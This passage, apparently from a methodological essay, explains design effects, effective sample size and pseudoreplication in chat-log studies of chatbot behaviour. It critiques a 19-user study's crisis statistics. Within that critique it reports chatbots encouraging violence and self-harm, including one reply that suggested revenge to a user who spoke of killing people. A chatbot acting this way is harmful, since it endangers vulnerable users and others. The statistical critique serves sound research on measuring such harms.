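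A prevalence figure therefore needs a fixed exposure, meaning the same number of messages from every user. Researchers could take 1,000 random messages from each log and report the share of users with at least one positive message among them. In the 19-user study, only 15 logs are long enough for this, and leaving out the other four would change which users the figure describes. A smaller sample, such as 100 messages, would keep all 19. If the exposure is a single message, the expected prevalence equals the user-average rate, because a random message from user i has probability pᵢ of being positive.

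Exposure can also mean calendar time. The logs of the 11 users with dated records each cover between 346 and 1,006 days. User 1 exchanged about 208 messages a day with the chatbot, and user 7, who has the longest record, exchanged about 18, so comparing users per week can give a very different result from comparing them per 1,000 messages. Kahan and colleagues recommend that trials with varying exposure state the duration they are interested in, such as the effect after six months, or say that they are averaging over different durations.

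### OpenAI's user and message shares

Few sources give both the share of users and the share of messages for the same behavior. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both for three kinds of sensitive conversation across all of ChatGPT.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
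| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is about 560,000. The three user shares can't be added together because some people show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially as its methods improve. It also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and with behaviors this rare, even a small error rate can affect the result.

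The message share equals the share of users affected, times how much they write compared with the average user, times the share of their messages that show the sign. For emotional attachment, the message share is a fifth of the user share. If affected users write as much as the average user, about one in five of their messages that week shows the sign. If they write five times as much, about one in 25 does. OpenAI doesn't publish how much affected users write, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. This calculation doesn't work for suicide because the two shares are defined differently. The user share includes only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation.

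You can't tell from a weekly share of users how many people are affected over a year. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If they were different people each week and the user base stayed the same, the yearly share would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%.

The share of messages expressing suicidal thoughts is similar in the 19-user study and OpenAI's data, but the share of users who wrote them is very different. The 69 messages that the researchers confirmed make up 0.04% of user messages, or 0.02% if the chatbot's messages are included, compared with OpenAI's 0.05%. Three of the 19 users, or 16%, wrote at least five such messages, which is about a hundred times OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% of users. Part of the difference comes from selection, since these people entered the study because of harmful experiences, and part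 from exposure, since most of the dated logs cover more than a year. The message share is still low because they also wrote so much about other things.

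## How many independent observations do the logs contain?

The pooled rate and the user average are both less precise than the number of messages suggests. We can use the design effect to calculate, for either rate, how many independent messages would give the same precision as the logs.

### The variance of correlated messages

Suppose researchers choose G users at random and take m messages from each, for a total of n = Gm. If the messages were independent, the share of positive messages would have variance σ²/n, where σ² = p(1 − p) is the variance of a single yes/no score.

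For messages from the same user, each pair adds a term to the variance of the total. The size of that term depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, which is the correlation between two messages from the same user. It equals the share of the total variance that lies between users and not within them. Each pair adds 2ρσ², and m messages form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so one user's total has variance

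mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Users are independent of each other, so the total over all G users has G times this variance. Dividing the total by n gives the share of positive messages, whose variance is

Gmσ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The bracket is the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The design effect is the factor by which the variance of the estimated rate exceeds what it would be with n independent messages. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of messages from different, randomly chosen users that would estimate the rate equally well. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) credits the idea to the statistician Leslie Kish, who introduced it in 1965 for surveys that sample people within neighborhoods.

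If ρ is 0, all users have the same rate, the design effect is 1 and every message counts as an independent observation. If ρ is 1, the behavior appears in all of a user's messages or in none, so a second message from the same user adds nothing and the effective sample size is the number of users. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values in LLM answers, is close to ρ = 1, with scenarios in place of users. It runs each of 225 short scenarios 30 times, at a setting that makes a model's answers almost identical every time. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

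For yes/no labels, ρ depends on how widely the users' own rates are spread. If τ is the standard deviation of those rates, then

ρ = τ² / (p(1 − p)).

In the invented population where half of all users have a rate of 80% and half have 10%, every user is 35 percentage points from the mean of 45%, so ρ = 0.35² / (0.45 × 0.55) = 0.495. With 10,000 replies from each of two users, the design effect is about 4,950, and the 20,000 replies give about as much information as four independent ones.

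A much smaller ρ can still matter, because the formula multiplies it by the number of messages per user. At ρ = 0.1, 1,000 messages are worth about 526 independent ones if they come from 100 users, but only 92 if they come from ten.

### When log lengths differ

If user i has mᵢ messages, that user's total has variance σ²[mᵢ + mᵢ(mᵢ − 1)ρ]. Adding these up and dividing by n² gives

DEFF = 1 + (M − 1)ρ, where M = (m₁² + m₂² + … + m_G²) / n.

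M is also an average log length, but it counts each log once for every message in it. This makes M the average length of the log that a randomly chosen message comes from. Longer logs count more, so M is larger than the plain average. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives the relationship as M = m̄(1 + CV²), where m̄ is the plain average and CV is the standard deviation of the log lengths divided by m̄.

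Anglin follows Kish in suggesting the plain average as a reasonable approximation of M. The approximation is reasonable in Anglin's simulations with longer sets of texts, where people supply about 30 texts each with a standard deviation of five, because M is only about 3% above the average. In the 19-user study, M is 60,403, nearly three times the plain average of 20,609 messages. User 1 alone accounts for 62% of the sum of squares.

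The table shows how many independent observations the study's 391,562 messages are equivalent to at three values of ρ. The last column is for the user-average rate, which needs a different formula.

| ρ | DEFF of the pooled rate | Effective sample size, pooled rate | Same, using the plain average length | Effective sample size, user-average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 605 | 647 | 1,891 | 1,764 |
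| 0.05 | 3,021 | 130 | 380 | 374 |
| 0.1 | 6,041 | 65 | 190 | 189 |

At ρ = 0.1, the messages estimate the pooled rate about as precisely as 65 independent messages would. The shortcut that uses the plain average overstates this number threefold. The standard error is about 78 times what the formula for independent messages gives.

These numbers hardly depend on which messages the researchers count. The rate of a chatbot behavior is calculated from the chatbot's messages alone, which make up a little over half of the total. If the chatbot wrote the same share of every log, M would shrink by the same factor as n, and the effective sample size at ρ = 0.1 would still be 65.

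The calculation assumes that the 19 people are a random sample of users and that log length is unrelated to the rate. The first assumption is false, and the second fails for romantic messages, whose pooled and user-average rates are far apart. Noonan examined a dataset with the second problem, 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, in which questions with more partial solutions tended to have lower scores. The design effect formula predicted that clustering would multiply the standard deviation by 5.55, but Noonan measured a factor of 4.46. Noonan warns that the formula can also underestimate the effect.

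### The effective number of users

Dividing n by M gives what statisticians call Kish's effective number of users:

(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_G)² / (m₁² + m₂² + … + m_G²).

The effective number of users equals the actual number, G, if all logs have the same length, and approaches 1 if one user supplies nearly all the data. For the 19 users it is 6.5, so a pooled rate from their logs is about as precise as one from six or seven users with equally long logs. In Schessl's collection of 202 conversations, one of the four users supplied 79.1% of the message pairs, and the effective number of users is 1.6.

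For long logs, the effective sample size of the pooled rate is close to the effective number of users divided by ρ. Deleting user 1's messages would therefore raise the effective number of users from 6.5 to 8.2 and, at ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size from 65 to 82. User 1's log contains useful information, but the pooled rate gives it so much weight that one person's peculiarities outweigh the other users' data. Deleting the log isn't a good remedy, though, because it would also change whose rate the study estimates.

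### A ceiling that more messages can't raise

The user-average rate gives every user the same weight. One user's own rate has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/mᵢ] as an estimate of the rate among users in general. The part with mᵢ shrinks as the log grows, but ρ stays. If all G users have very long logs, the average of their rates has variance σ²ρ/G, which is the variance of a share among G/ρ independent messages. The effective sample size therefore can't exceed

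G / ρ,

however many messages each person supplies.

With 19 users and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 190, and the actual logs reach 189. Doubling every log would add less than one, while just 100 random messages from a twentieth user would add about nine. A random sample of 100 messages from each of the 19 users, 1,900 in total, would be worth 174 independent messages. More than 99% of the messages therefore add little precision to the estimate of a common behavior's user-average rate, although they are still valuable for finding rare behaviors and studying how conversations develop.

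In the table, the plain-average shortcut gives almost the same results as the user average because both approach G/ρ. A researcher who uses the shortcut for a pooled rate is in effect reporting the precision of a different estimate.

Observations from a single cluster are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which is about people's choices between two AI models' answers, gives the number of correlated judgments needed to match n₀ independent ones as n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ). At ρ = 0.1, it takes 81 correlated judgments to match nine independent ones and 891 to match 9.9, and no number is enough to match ten.

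Running an LLM annotator many times on each message is a poor substitute for adding a second, different annotator, because repeated ratings by one model add very little information after the first few. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model had an intraclass correlation (ICC) between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, so they were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Even with the least correlated model, no number of repeated ratings would be worth more than 1.99 independent ones.

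### Estimating ρ from yes/no labels

The usual method is analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares how much the users' rates differ with how much they would differ by chance if everyone had the same underlying rate. Anglin uses it for texts grouped by person. Noonan also describes a more direct method based on counts. If yᵢ is the number of positive messages from user i and p̂ is the pooled rate, then

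estimated DEFF = G/(G − 1) × [(y₁ − m₁p̂)² + … + (y_G − m_Gp̂)²] / [n p̂(1 − p̂)].

Each squared term measures how far a user's count is from the count expected at the pooled rate. Solving DEFF = 1 + (M − 1)ρ then gives an estimate of ρ.

With only two users, as in the example of A and B, the estimate of ρ is far too high or far too low, even with 10,000 replies from each. The pooled rate of 45% predicts 4,500 flattering replies per user, but A has 8,000 and B has 1,000. This gives an estimated design effect of about 9,900 and an estimated ρ of 0.99, while the true ρ in that population is 0.495. If both users had a rate of 80%, their counts would have matched the prediction almost perfectly, and the estimate of ρ would have been close to 0.

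Nineteen users give a better estimate, but it is still too imprecise. If their rates followed a bell curve, a 95% interval for the variance between users would run from about 0.57 to 2.2 times the estimate. An estimated ρ of 0.1 would then be compatible with true values from about 0.06 to 0.22, and the ceiling G/ρ could be between about 90 and 330. Real rates are often more skewed, with most users near zero and a few very high, which makes the estimate even less stable.

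Mehta and colleagues report an interval about this wide for the 19 users. In their model, the standard deviation of users' baseline tendency to endorse delusions is 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.38. When both ends are squared to give variances, the upper end is 3.7 times the lower end.

Two methods of estimating ρ can also disagree on the same data. Noonan tested both on 14,041 sentences from 946 documents. A language model had scored each document's sentences, and Noonan recorded which sentences scored below a cutoff that 90% of them meet. The count method estimated ρ at 0.037, and ANOVA estimated it at 0.063. Noonan then repeatedly sampled whole documents, about 1,000 sentences at a time, and found that each sample was worth about 485 independent sentences. The count method had predicted 497 and ANOVA 372. The count method was closer on this dataset, which has hundreds of clusters,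 but this doesn't show which method is better with 19 clusters.

### Why each behavior has its own ρ

The same logs can have a high ρ for one behavior and a low one for another. If a chatbot praises each user in roughly two thirds of its replies to them, ρ for praise is small. If it is romantic with a few users and businesslike with the rest, ρ for romance is large.

Moore and colleagues don't publish individual users' rates, so outsiders can't estimate ρ directly. But for romantic messages from chatbots, the gap between the pooled rate (21.5%) and the user average (9.1%) gives a lower limit on ρ. This gap of 12.4 points equals the covariance between log length and rate, divided by the mean log length. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of log length is 1.39 times its mean. So if the chatbot's messages are spread across users in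 the same way as all messages, the users' rates must have a standard deviation of at least 12.4 / 1.39 = 8.9 points. That implies a ρ of at least about 0.1 when p is the user average, or 0.05 when p is the pooled rate. For praise, the two rates are almost equal, so the same calculation gives no useful lower limit.

Rare behaviors usually have a small ρ because every user's rate is close to zero, but they are still hard to measure. At ρ = 0.001, the messages in the 19-user study would be equivalent to about 6,400 independent ones. Suicidal thoughts appeared in about 0.04% of user messages, so 6,400 independent messages would contain only two or three such messages on average.

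The effective sample size also depends on the cutoff researchers use to turn scores into yes or no. In Noonan's documents, ρ was 0.135 with a cutoff at the median score and 0.027 with one at the 95th percentile. About 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents were equivalent to 217 independent ones at the median cutoff and 621 at the higher one. Researchers also have to choose a cutoff when an LLM annotator scores messages from 0 to 10, and moving it from 7 to 9 can change ρ as well as the rate. A dataset therefore has no single effective sample size, and researchers need to calculate one for each result.

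### Correlations measured in language-model data

Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four AI models to recommend real estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in European cities. Each model answered each of the 120 prompts five times, which gave 2,400 responses. Żatuchin recorded whether each response named an individual professional. The ICC within prompts was 0.258, so with 20 responses per prompt the design effect was 5.90, and the 2,400 responses were equivalent to about 407 independent responses. The design effect was 2.31 for prompts about Poland and 8.86 for prompts about the Baltic states, which correspond to ICCs of about 0.07 and 0.41. A single ICC for a whole dataset can hide differences this large between its parts.

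In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, the clusters are sets of about 45 questions derived from the same rule. The ICC was high, from 0.872 to 0.914 across 30 models, because a model that gets one question right usually gets its variants right too. For a model that answered 75% of questions correctly, accounting for this clustering widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

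The clusters in these two examples are prompts and rules. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) is closer to chat logs because its clusters are people, who rated messages written by an LLM. Most ICCs were between 0.54 and 0.82, with the highest for how scared a message made people feel, but the ICC for perceived empathy was only 0.23. These values may be higher than they would be for a chatbot's behavior because they measure people's reactions, and some people give high ratings to everything. None of the three sources measures how much misbehavior varies between users, but they suggest that an ICC of 0.1 is not a pessimistic guess.

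Clustering doesn't always reduce precision. All four of Żatuchin's models answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts affected every model and largely canceled out when Żatuchin compared the models. The same holds for comparisons within users' logs, such as between replies in long and short conversations. If each user has both kinds, a user who gets a lot of flattery raises both rates, and the ordinary design effect would understate the comparison's precision.

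### Conversations and neighboring messages

So far we have assumed that every pair of messages from one user has the same correlation. In real logs, messages from the same conversation are usually more alike than messages from different conversations, and neighboring messages are more alike still.

In Mehta and colleagues' model, a delusional chatbot message loses half its influence on the chatbot's later messages after about 2.5 chatbot turns. New delusional messages often arrive before the influence of earlier ones has faded, so the influence accumulates. This accumulated influence remained measurably correlated across 17 chatbot messages.

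Statisticians call the correlation between one observation and the next the lag-1 autocorrelation, written r here. Schessl measured a median r of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.16 for three labels, with the highest for manipulative replies. In the simplest model, the correlation is r between neighbors, r² two steps apart, r³ three steps apart and so on. Adding up all the pairs in a long conversation gives a design effect of (1 + r)/(1 − r), so n messages are worth

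n(1 − r) / (1 + r).

With r = 0.35, 100 successive messages carry about as much information as 48 independent ones from the same conversation. This roughly twofold reduction stays the same however long the conversation gets, because the correlation between messages falls toward zero as they get further apart. The similarity between messages from one user does not fall in this way, so its design effect is in the thousands. Keeping only every twentieth message removes most of the serial dependence but almost none of the dependence caused by having few users.

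Conversations also differ in their overall level of the labeled behavior. In Schessl's data, 40.3% of the variation in the manipulation label lay between conversations, whereas serial dependence with r = 0.35 would produce only about 3.5%. Schessl found 65 statistically significant associations between measures of the text and the labels when treating turns as independent. All 65 remained significant after a correction for serial dependence alone, but only 35 did after Schessl also allowed for differences between conversations.

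Some of this similarity may come from the labeling. Schessl's LLM annotator received a summary of the whole conversation and its five preceding labels, and the annotator in the 19-user study received the three messages before the one it was labeling. This shared context can make neighboring labels more similar than the behavior they describe.

The design effect can include conversations as a separate layer. Let ρ_c be the correlation between two messages from the same conversation and ρ_u the correlation between two messages from the same user but different conversations. Then

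DEFF = 1 + (C − 1)ρ_c + (M − C)ρ_u,

where C is the sum of squared conversation lengths divided by n. Moore and colleagues don't publish all 4,761 conversation lengths, but C must be below 5,067, the length of the longest one. Suppose it is 1,000 and ρ_c is 0.4. If ρ_u is 0.1, the effective sample size of the pooled rate falls only from 65 to 62, because differences between users already account for most of the variance. If ρ_u is 0.01, it falls from 647 to 394.

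## When does a finding rest on counting the same user many times?

A low effective sample size is misleading only if researchers ignore it and calculate a margin of error, or test for a difference, as if every message came from a different person. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated observations of one unit as independent when drawing an inference.

### The critique of ecology

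*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) introduced the term "pseudoreplication" with an example about rotting leaves. Researchers want to know whether maple leaves decay at different speeds 1 meter and 10 meters down in a lake. They put eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, and a significance test finds a difference between the two sets of bags. The test shows that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might differ just as much, so the result isn't reliable evidence about the effect of depth. To test that, the researchers would have to spread the bags over several places at each depth.

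Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as using inferential statistics, such as significance tests, to show the effect of a treatment when researchers applied it to only one unit or when their repeated observations are not independent. The error comes from combining such data with such a test, so eight bags at one spot are still a good way to measure decay there.

Hurlbert examined 176 field experiments reported in 156 papers, most of them from the late 1970s. Pseudoreplication occurred in 48 of the experiments, which was 27% of the total and 48% of the 101 that used inferential statistics. Among these 101, the share was lowest for freshwater plankton (26%), where experiments are easiest to repeat, and higher for small mammals (57%) and animals living on the seabed (62%). Graduate students who surveyed a wider range of biology papers found pseudoreplication in 26% of the 191 reports that used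 inferential statistics and described their design clearly.

Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* that more than half of published experiments in some fields still contain pseudoreplication. They suggest that researchers may resist the right analysis when their hypothesis is about the repeated observations themselves. For example, a researcher may treat pregnant rodents but want to learn about the pups. People who study chat logs are in a similar position, because they recruit users but want to learn about replies.

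More data can make the mistake worse. In another of Hurlbert's invented examples, one half of a field has 52 beetles per square meter and the other half has 50. Researchers spray one half with a herbicide that doesn't affect beetles, then count beetles in sample squares on both sides. When a treatment has no effect, a test at the usual 5% level should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Here it does so 6% of the time with three squares per side, 42% with 100 and 88% with 300, because it detects a difference that existed before anyone sprayed. If the researchers instead pick small plots at random across the whole field and spray half of them, the false alarm rate stays at 5% however many plots they use.

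### Four types of pseudoreplication in chat logs

Hurlbert distinguished several types, and each has an equivalent in transcript research.

Simple pseudoreplication occurs when each treatment has only one unit. Suppose user A talks only to an older model and user B only to a newer one, and a test on the 20,000 replies they receive finds more flattery from the older model. The difference could come from the model or the person. A comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the 19-user study would have a milder version of this problem, since one user accounts for roughly 40% of the GPT-5 messages.

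In temporal pseudoreplication, the repeated observations come from different dates. A researcher might follow one user for ten weeks before a model update and ten weeks after it, then analyze the weeks as 20 independent observations. If the user lost a job around the time of the update, the effect of losing it would look like an effect of the new model. Measuring the same user repeatedly is fine, and often useful, as long as the analysis doesn't treat the weeks as separate people.

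Sacrificial pseudoreplication occurs when researchers have several units per treatment but pool the observations, which discards the information about how much the units differ. Hurlbert's example compares the sex ratio of voles in two plots with foxes and two without. Males made up 63% and 56% of the voles in one pair of plots and 60% and 43% in the other. Pooling the animals gives 61% against 44%, a statistically significant difference. But 227 of the 303 voles came from the plot with 43% males, so that plot dominates the result. Averaging the plot percentages instead gives 59.5% and 51.5%, and a t-test on the four percentages gives a p-value of about 0.48, which is no evidence of a difference. A user with 121,415 messages can dominate a pooled analysis of chat logs in the same way.

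In implicit pseudoreplication, researchers publish error bars based on repeated observations of the same few units and treat bars that don't overlap as proof of a treatment effect, without running a statistical test. Hurlbert reserved this label for researchers who seem unaware of the limitation and don't warn readers about it.

### Thousands of cells from a few people

Single-cell biology has almost the same data structure as chat-log research. Researchers measure gene activity in thousands of individual cells from a few people or animals, often to find which genes are more active in patients than in healthy people. Cells from the same person resemble each other because they share genes and an environment.

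In *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021) simulated single-cell data with no real difference between two groups of people. With five people per group and about 50 cells per person, a widely used method that treated cells as independent falsely detected a difference 56% of the time at a nominal 5% level. With 500 cells per person, the rate was 86%.

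Having 40 people per group instead of five didn't help, as the rates were 56% and 89%. The design effect explains why. Ignoring it makes the standard error too small by a factor of √DEFF, so the test statistic comes out too large by the same factor. If Z follows the standard bell curve, a test at the 5% level then gives a false alarm with probability

P( |Z| > 1.96 / √DEFF ).

The design effect depends on the number of observations per user, not the number of users. For chat logs with an intraclass correlation (ICC, ρ) of 0.1, the formula gives a false alarm rate of about 55% with 100 messages per user and 85% with 1,000, whether the study has ten users or 10,000. Recruiting more users makes a valid analysis more precise, but it doesn't lower the false alarm rate of an analysis that treats each message as independent.

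Zimmerman and colleagues also tried removing each person's average from the data, then treating the cells as independent. With five people per group, this still gave false alarm rates of 64% to 80%. The adjustment removes the differences between people, which are needed to estimate how much two groups would differ by chance.

Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, looked for the same problem in real data. They took 14 datasets with at least six untreated samples each and randomly split each dataset's untreated samples into two groups. Methods that compared individual cells produced far too many false positives. In one dataset of human blood cells, these methods wrongly identified hundreds of genes as differing between the two untreated groups.

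The team also compared 14 statistical methods on 18 datasets that each had a separate measurement of the whole cell population as a reference. The six best methods all combined the cells from each individual into a single value before testing, which is called pseudobulk. To find out why this worked, the researchers combined random groups of cells instead, and the advantage disappeared. Combining cells helps only if each group comes from one individual. Similarly, averaging random batches of 1,000 chat messages would not solve the problem, but computing one rate per user would.

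Squair and colleagues then applied a cell-level test and a pseudobulk test to tissue from mice with spinal cord injuries. They used a different laboratory technique to check 19 genes that only one of the tests had identified. It confirmed five of the six genes from the pseudobulk test but only three of the 13 from the cell-level test. They found the problem again in a second type of gene data and expected it to affect any technology that takes many observations from each individual. It was also likely to be worse in humans, who vary more than laboratory mice. Chatbot users differ in their interests, habits and moods, and researchers can't standardize them as they can mice.

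Anyone with a set of chat logs could randomly split the users into two groups, run the planned message-level test, and repeat this many times. If far more than 5% of the splits give a significant result, differences between people are producing false positives.

Biologists still disagree about the best remedy. Zimmerman and colleagues preferred mixed models, which analyze every cell but allow each person a different baseline. In their simulations, the pseudobulk method that averaged each person's cells gave false alarms only about 2% of the time. This made it stricter than necessary and more likely to miss real differences, especially when some people supplied many more cells than others. Squair and colleagues found mixed models much slower than pseudobulk and no more accurate in datasets with at least 500 cells. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of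 pseudobulk methods*, corrected what they considered flaws in the Zimmerman team's comparison and found that pseudobulk performed better. Zimmerman, Evans and Langefeld (2022) replied that the ranking was a minor point, since both approaches account for the correlation within a person.

*Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* (2022) compared 18 methods and also favored pseudobulk overall, but it found both approaches effective at limiting false discoveries. According to *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* (2025), researchers still don't agree on which method to use. But all sides agree that treating one person's cells as independent is wrong.

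### How chatbots responded to violent and suicidal messages

In the 19-user study, this criticism applies most to the figures for people in crisis, because Moore and colleagues treated each violent or suicidal message as an independent trial. From 82 violent messages, they estimated that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%.

We can work out the counts behind these percentages because the model adds two imaginary trials at the behavior's baseline rate, which is close to zero here. The 33.3% therefore corresponds to 28 positive trials out of 82 (28/84 = 33.3%), and the 16.7% corresponds to 14 (14/84 = 16.7%). Without the imaginary trials, 14 out of 82 is 17.1%, which supports the suspicion that the 17% the paper's text gives for encouraging violence is really the rate of discouraging it. By the same calculation, the 9.9% for encouraging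 self-harm corresponds to seven of the 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts.

Only two of the 19 users wrote more than four of the violent messages. The paper doesn't give each user's exact count, but the other 17 wrote at most 68 in total, so the two wrote at least 14 of the 82 and may have written all of them. For suicidal thoughts, three users wrote more than four messages each.

Suppose two users wrote 40 violent messages each and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the 80 messages count as about nine independent observations. With the same ρ, the study's 82 messages would count as about 48 if they were spread as evenly as the published counts allow, and as about five if one user wrote 77 and another wrote five. The study's model treats all 82 as independent and gives a 95% interval from about 24% to 44%. With only nine independent observations, the interval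 would be roughly three times as wide.

The percentage may not describe any user's experience, either. The published totals don't rule out that two users wrote 41 violent messages each and that all 28 positive trials belonged to one of them. The rate would then be 68% for that user and zero for the other.

The trials can also overlap. Each trial covers the three messages after a user's violent message, which include two chatbot replies if the user and the chatbot take turns. If the user's next message is also violent, the second reply also counts in the next trial, so one encouraging reply can make two trials positive. The 28 positive trials could therefore come from as few as 14 replies.

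Chatbots discouraged self-harm in 40 of 69 cases but discouraged violence in only 14 of 82. The paper doesn't report a test of this difference. An ordinary test that treats all 151 messages as independent gives a p-value of less than one in a million. With a design effect of 8.8 in both groups, the p-value would be about 0.08, and even that relies on a formula meant for many more people. Models may well handle suicidal messages better than violent ones, but the gap could also reflect how a few individuals talked to their chatbots.

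Other counts in the paper are evidence that the behavior extends beyond one or two people. The annotator flagged 179 chatbot messages as encouraging or facilitating violence, and six of the 19 logs contained at least five of them. For self-harm, it flagged 106 messages, and five logs contained at least five. The researchers checked each label on the users' violent and suicidal messages by hand, but they did not check each of these labels. If the labels are broadly right, these counts are better evidence of how widely the behavior occurred among the 19 users than a percentage of 82 messages.

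Differences between users can also affect the finding that a chatbot is more likely to express romantic interest after the user has done so. Imagine two users with equally long logs. Half of the chatbot's replies to the first user are romantic, whatever that user writes, and none of its replies to the second are. Only the first user writes romantic messages. The chance of a romantic reply is then 50% after a romantic message and 25% across both logs, which gives an odds ratio of 3 even though the chatbot never reacts to what the user has just written. The study's odds ratio of 7.4 likewise compares replies after a romantic message with the overall rate in all 19 logs. Comparing messages within each user's log would separate the chatbot's reaction from the differences between users.

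### Replies to the critique

Pseudoreplication can't undermine a plain description of the logs. If the labels are correct, chatbots encouraged violence after 28 of the 82 violent messages, and they discouraged self-harm more often than violence.

Hurlbert accepted evidence from a single experimental unit. Ecologists often cannot replicate a treatment on a whole lake or river, so an experiment on one may be the best or only option. He praised studies in which researchers deforested a valley or fertilized entire lakes and demonstrated the effects convincingly with almost no inferential statistics. He objected to tests that make tentative conclusions look more rigorous than they are. The chat logs contain similarly direct evidence. One user wrote about wanting to kill people at an AI company, and the chatbot suggested first trying to resurrect the user's AI girlfriend, then taking revenge if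 the user still wanted to. That exchange alone shows that the safeguards could fail badly.

In 2001, the ecologist Lauri Oksanen asked whether pseudoreplication was a "pseudoissue". He argued that strictly demanding replication would rule out valuable large-scale experiments, which can still test a theory's predictions. This defense works for claims that a few cases can refute, such as the claim that a model never encourages violence. It doesn't make 33.3% an estimate for other users. In his reply, Hurlbert agreed that valid tests exist for certain experiments without replicated treatments. A researcher could, for example, randomly assign one volunteer's conversations to two model versions. With suitable precautions against carryover between conversations, a test could show that the versions behave differently with that volunteer, but not that they do so with everyone.

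In 2009, the psychologists Jeffrey Schank and Thomas Koehnle called pseudoreplication a "pseudoproblem". Part of their case was that researchers have to examine whether observations are independent in the data at hand, because no general rule about units can settle it. This argument can support analyses in which users contribute few messages and hardly differ. With 40 messages from each of two users and a ρ of 0.01, the 80 messages would carry about as much information as 58 independent ones. But someone has to show that ρ is that small, which takes far more than two users. Finding no significant difference between the two isn't enough, because a small sample can easily miss a real one. Hurlbert had already criticized ecologists who used such a result to justify pooling their plots.

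According to *GYROval*'s summary of work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues, whether to adjust for clustering depends on how the observations entered the sample and how researchers assigned the treatment. Correlation within clusters is not enough to justify an adjustment. A random draw of messages from the 19 logs therefore needs no adjustment for users when the goal is to estimate the pooled rate in those logs. Nor does a company need one if it draws messages at random from all its users' logs to estimate the pooled rate on its platform. In an experiment with a new model version, it also matters whether researchers assign the version to single conversations or to whole users, because assigning it to users gives all of a user's conversations the same version.

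This reasoning applies to random samples of messages and to experiments that randomize below the level of the user, but not to the crisis figures when they are used as estimates for chatbot users in general. For those estimates, the sampled units are people, because adding one person's log to the data added all of that person's violent messages at once.

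## How wide should the margin of error be with only a few users?

If researchers sample people, the margin of error has to reflect how much people differ. The most direct way to do this is to reduce each user's log to a single number and analyze only those numbers.

### One number per user

Suppose researchers draw five users at random and find that a chatbot flatters them in 12%, 25%, 31%, 44% and 58% of its replies. They can then calculate an interval for the user-average rate:

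1. Average the five rates, which gives 34%.
2. Square each rate's distance from 34 and add the squares: 484 + 81 + 9 + 100 + 576 = 1,250. Divide by 4, one less than the number of users, and take the square root. The standard deviation is 17.7 points.
3. Divide by √5. The standard error is 7.9 points.
4. Multiply by 2.78, the critical value explained below. The margin is 22 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 56%. If each user had received 10,000 replies, the formula for independent messages would have given a margin of 0.4 points.

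The critical value is larger than the usual 1.96 because the standard deviation is an estimate, and with five users it is often much too small. The t distribution allows for this error. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of users minus one (G − 1). The last column of the table gives the margin when the users' rates have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Users | Critical value | Margin (points) |
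|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.96 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 2.10 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 2.45 | 18.5 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 21.0 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 12.71 | 179.7 |

For users A and B, with rates of 80% and 10%, the standard error is 35 points and the margin of error is 445 points. The resulting interval includes every possible average rate, from 0% to 100%.

The calculation doesn't use the number of messages. A short log gives a noisier rate, but that noise adds to the differences between users' rates, so the standard deviation already includes it.

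The method also works for other quantities, such as regression coefficients. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes a version in which researchers estimate the same coefficient separately for each cluster and then apply the t interval to those estimates. This can fail when some clusters lack the data needed for the comparison. In the 19-user study, for example, five users supplied only one conversation each, so researchers can't check whether those users' conversations last longer when a behavior occurs.

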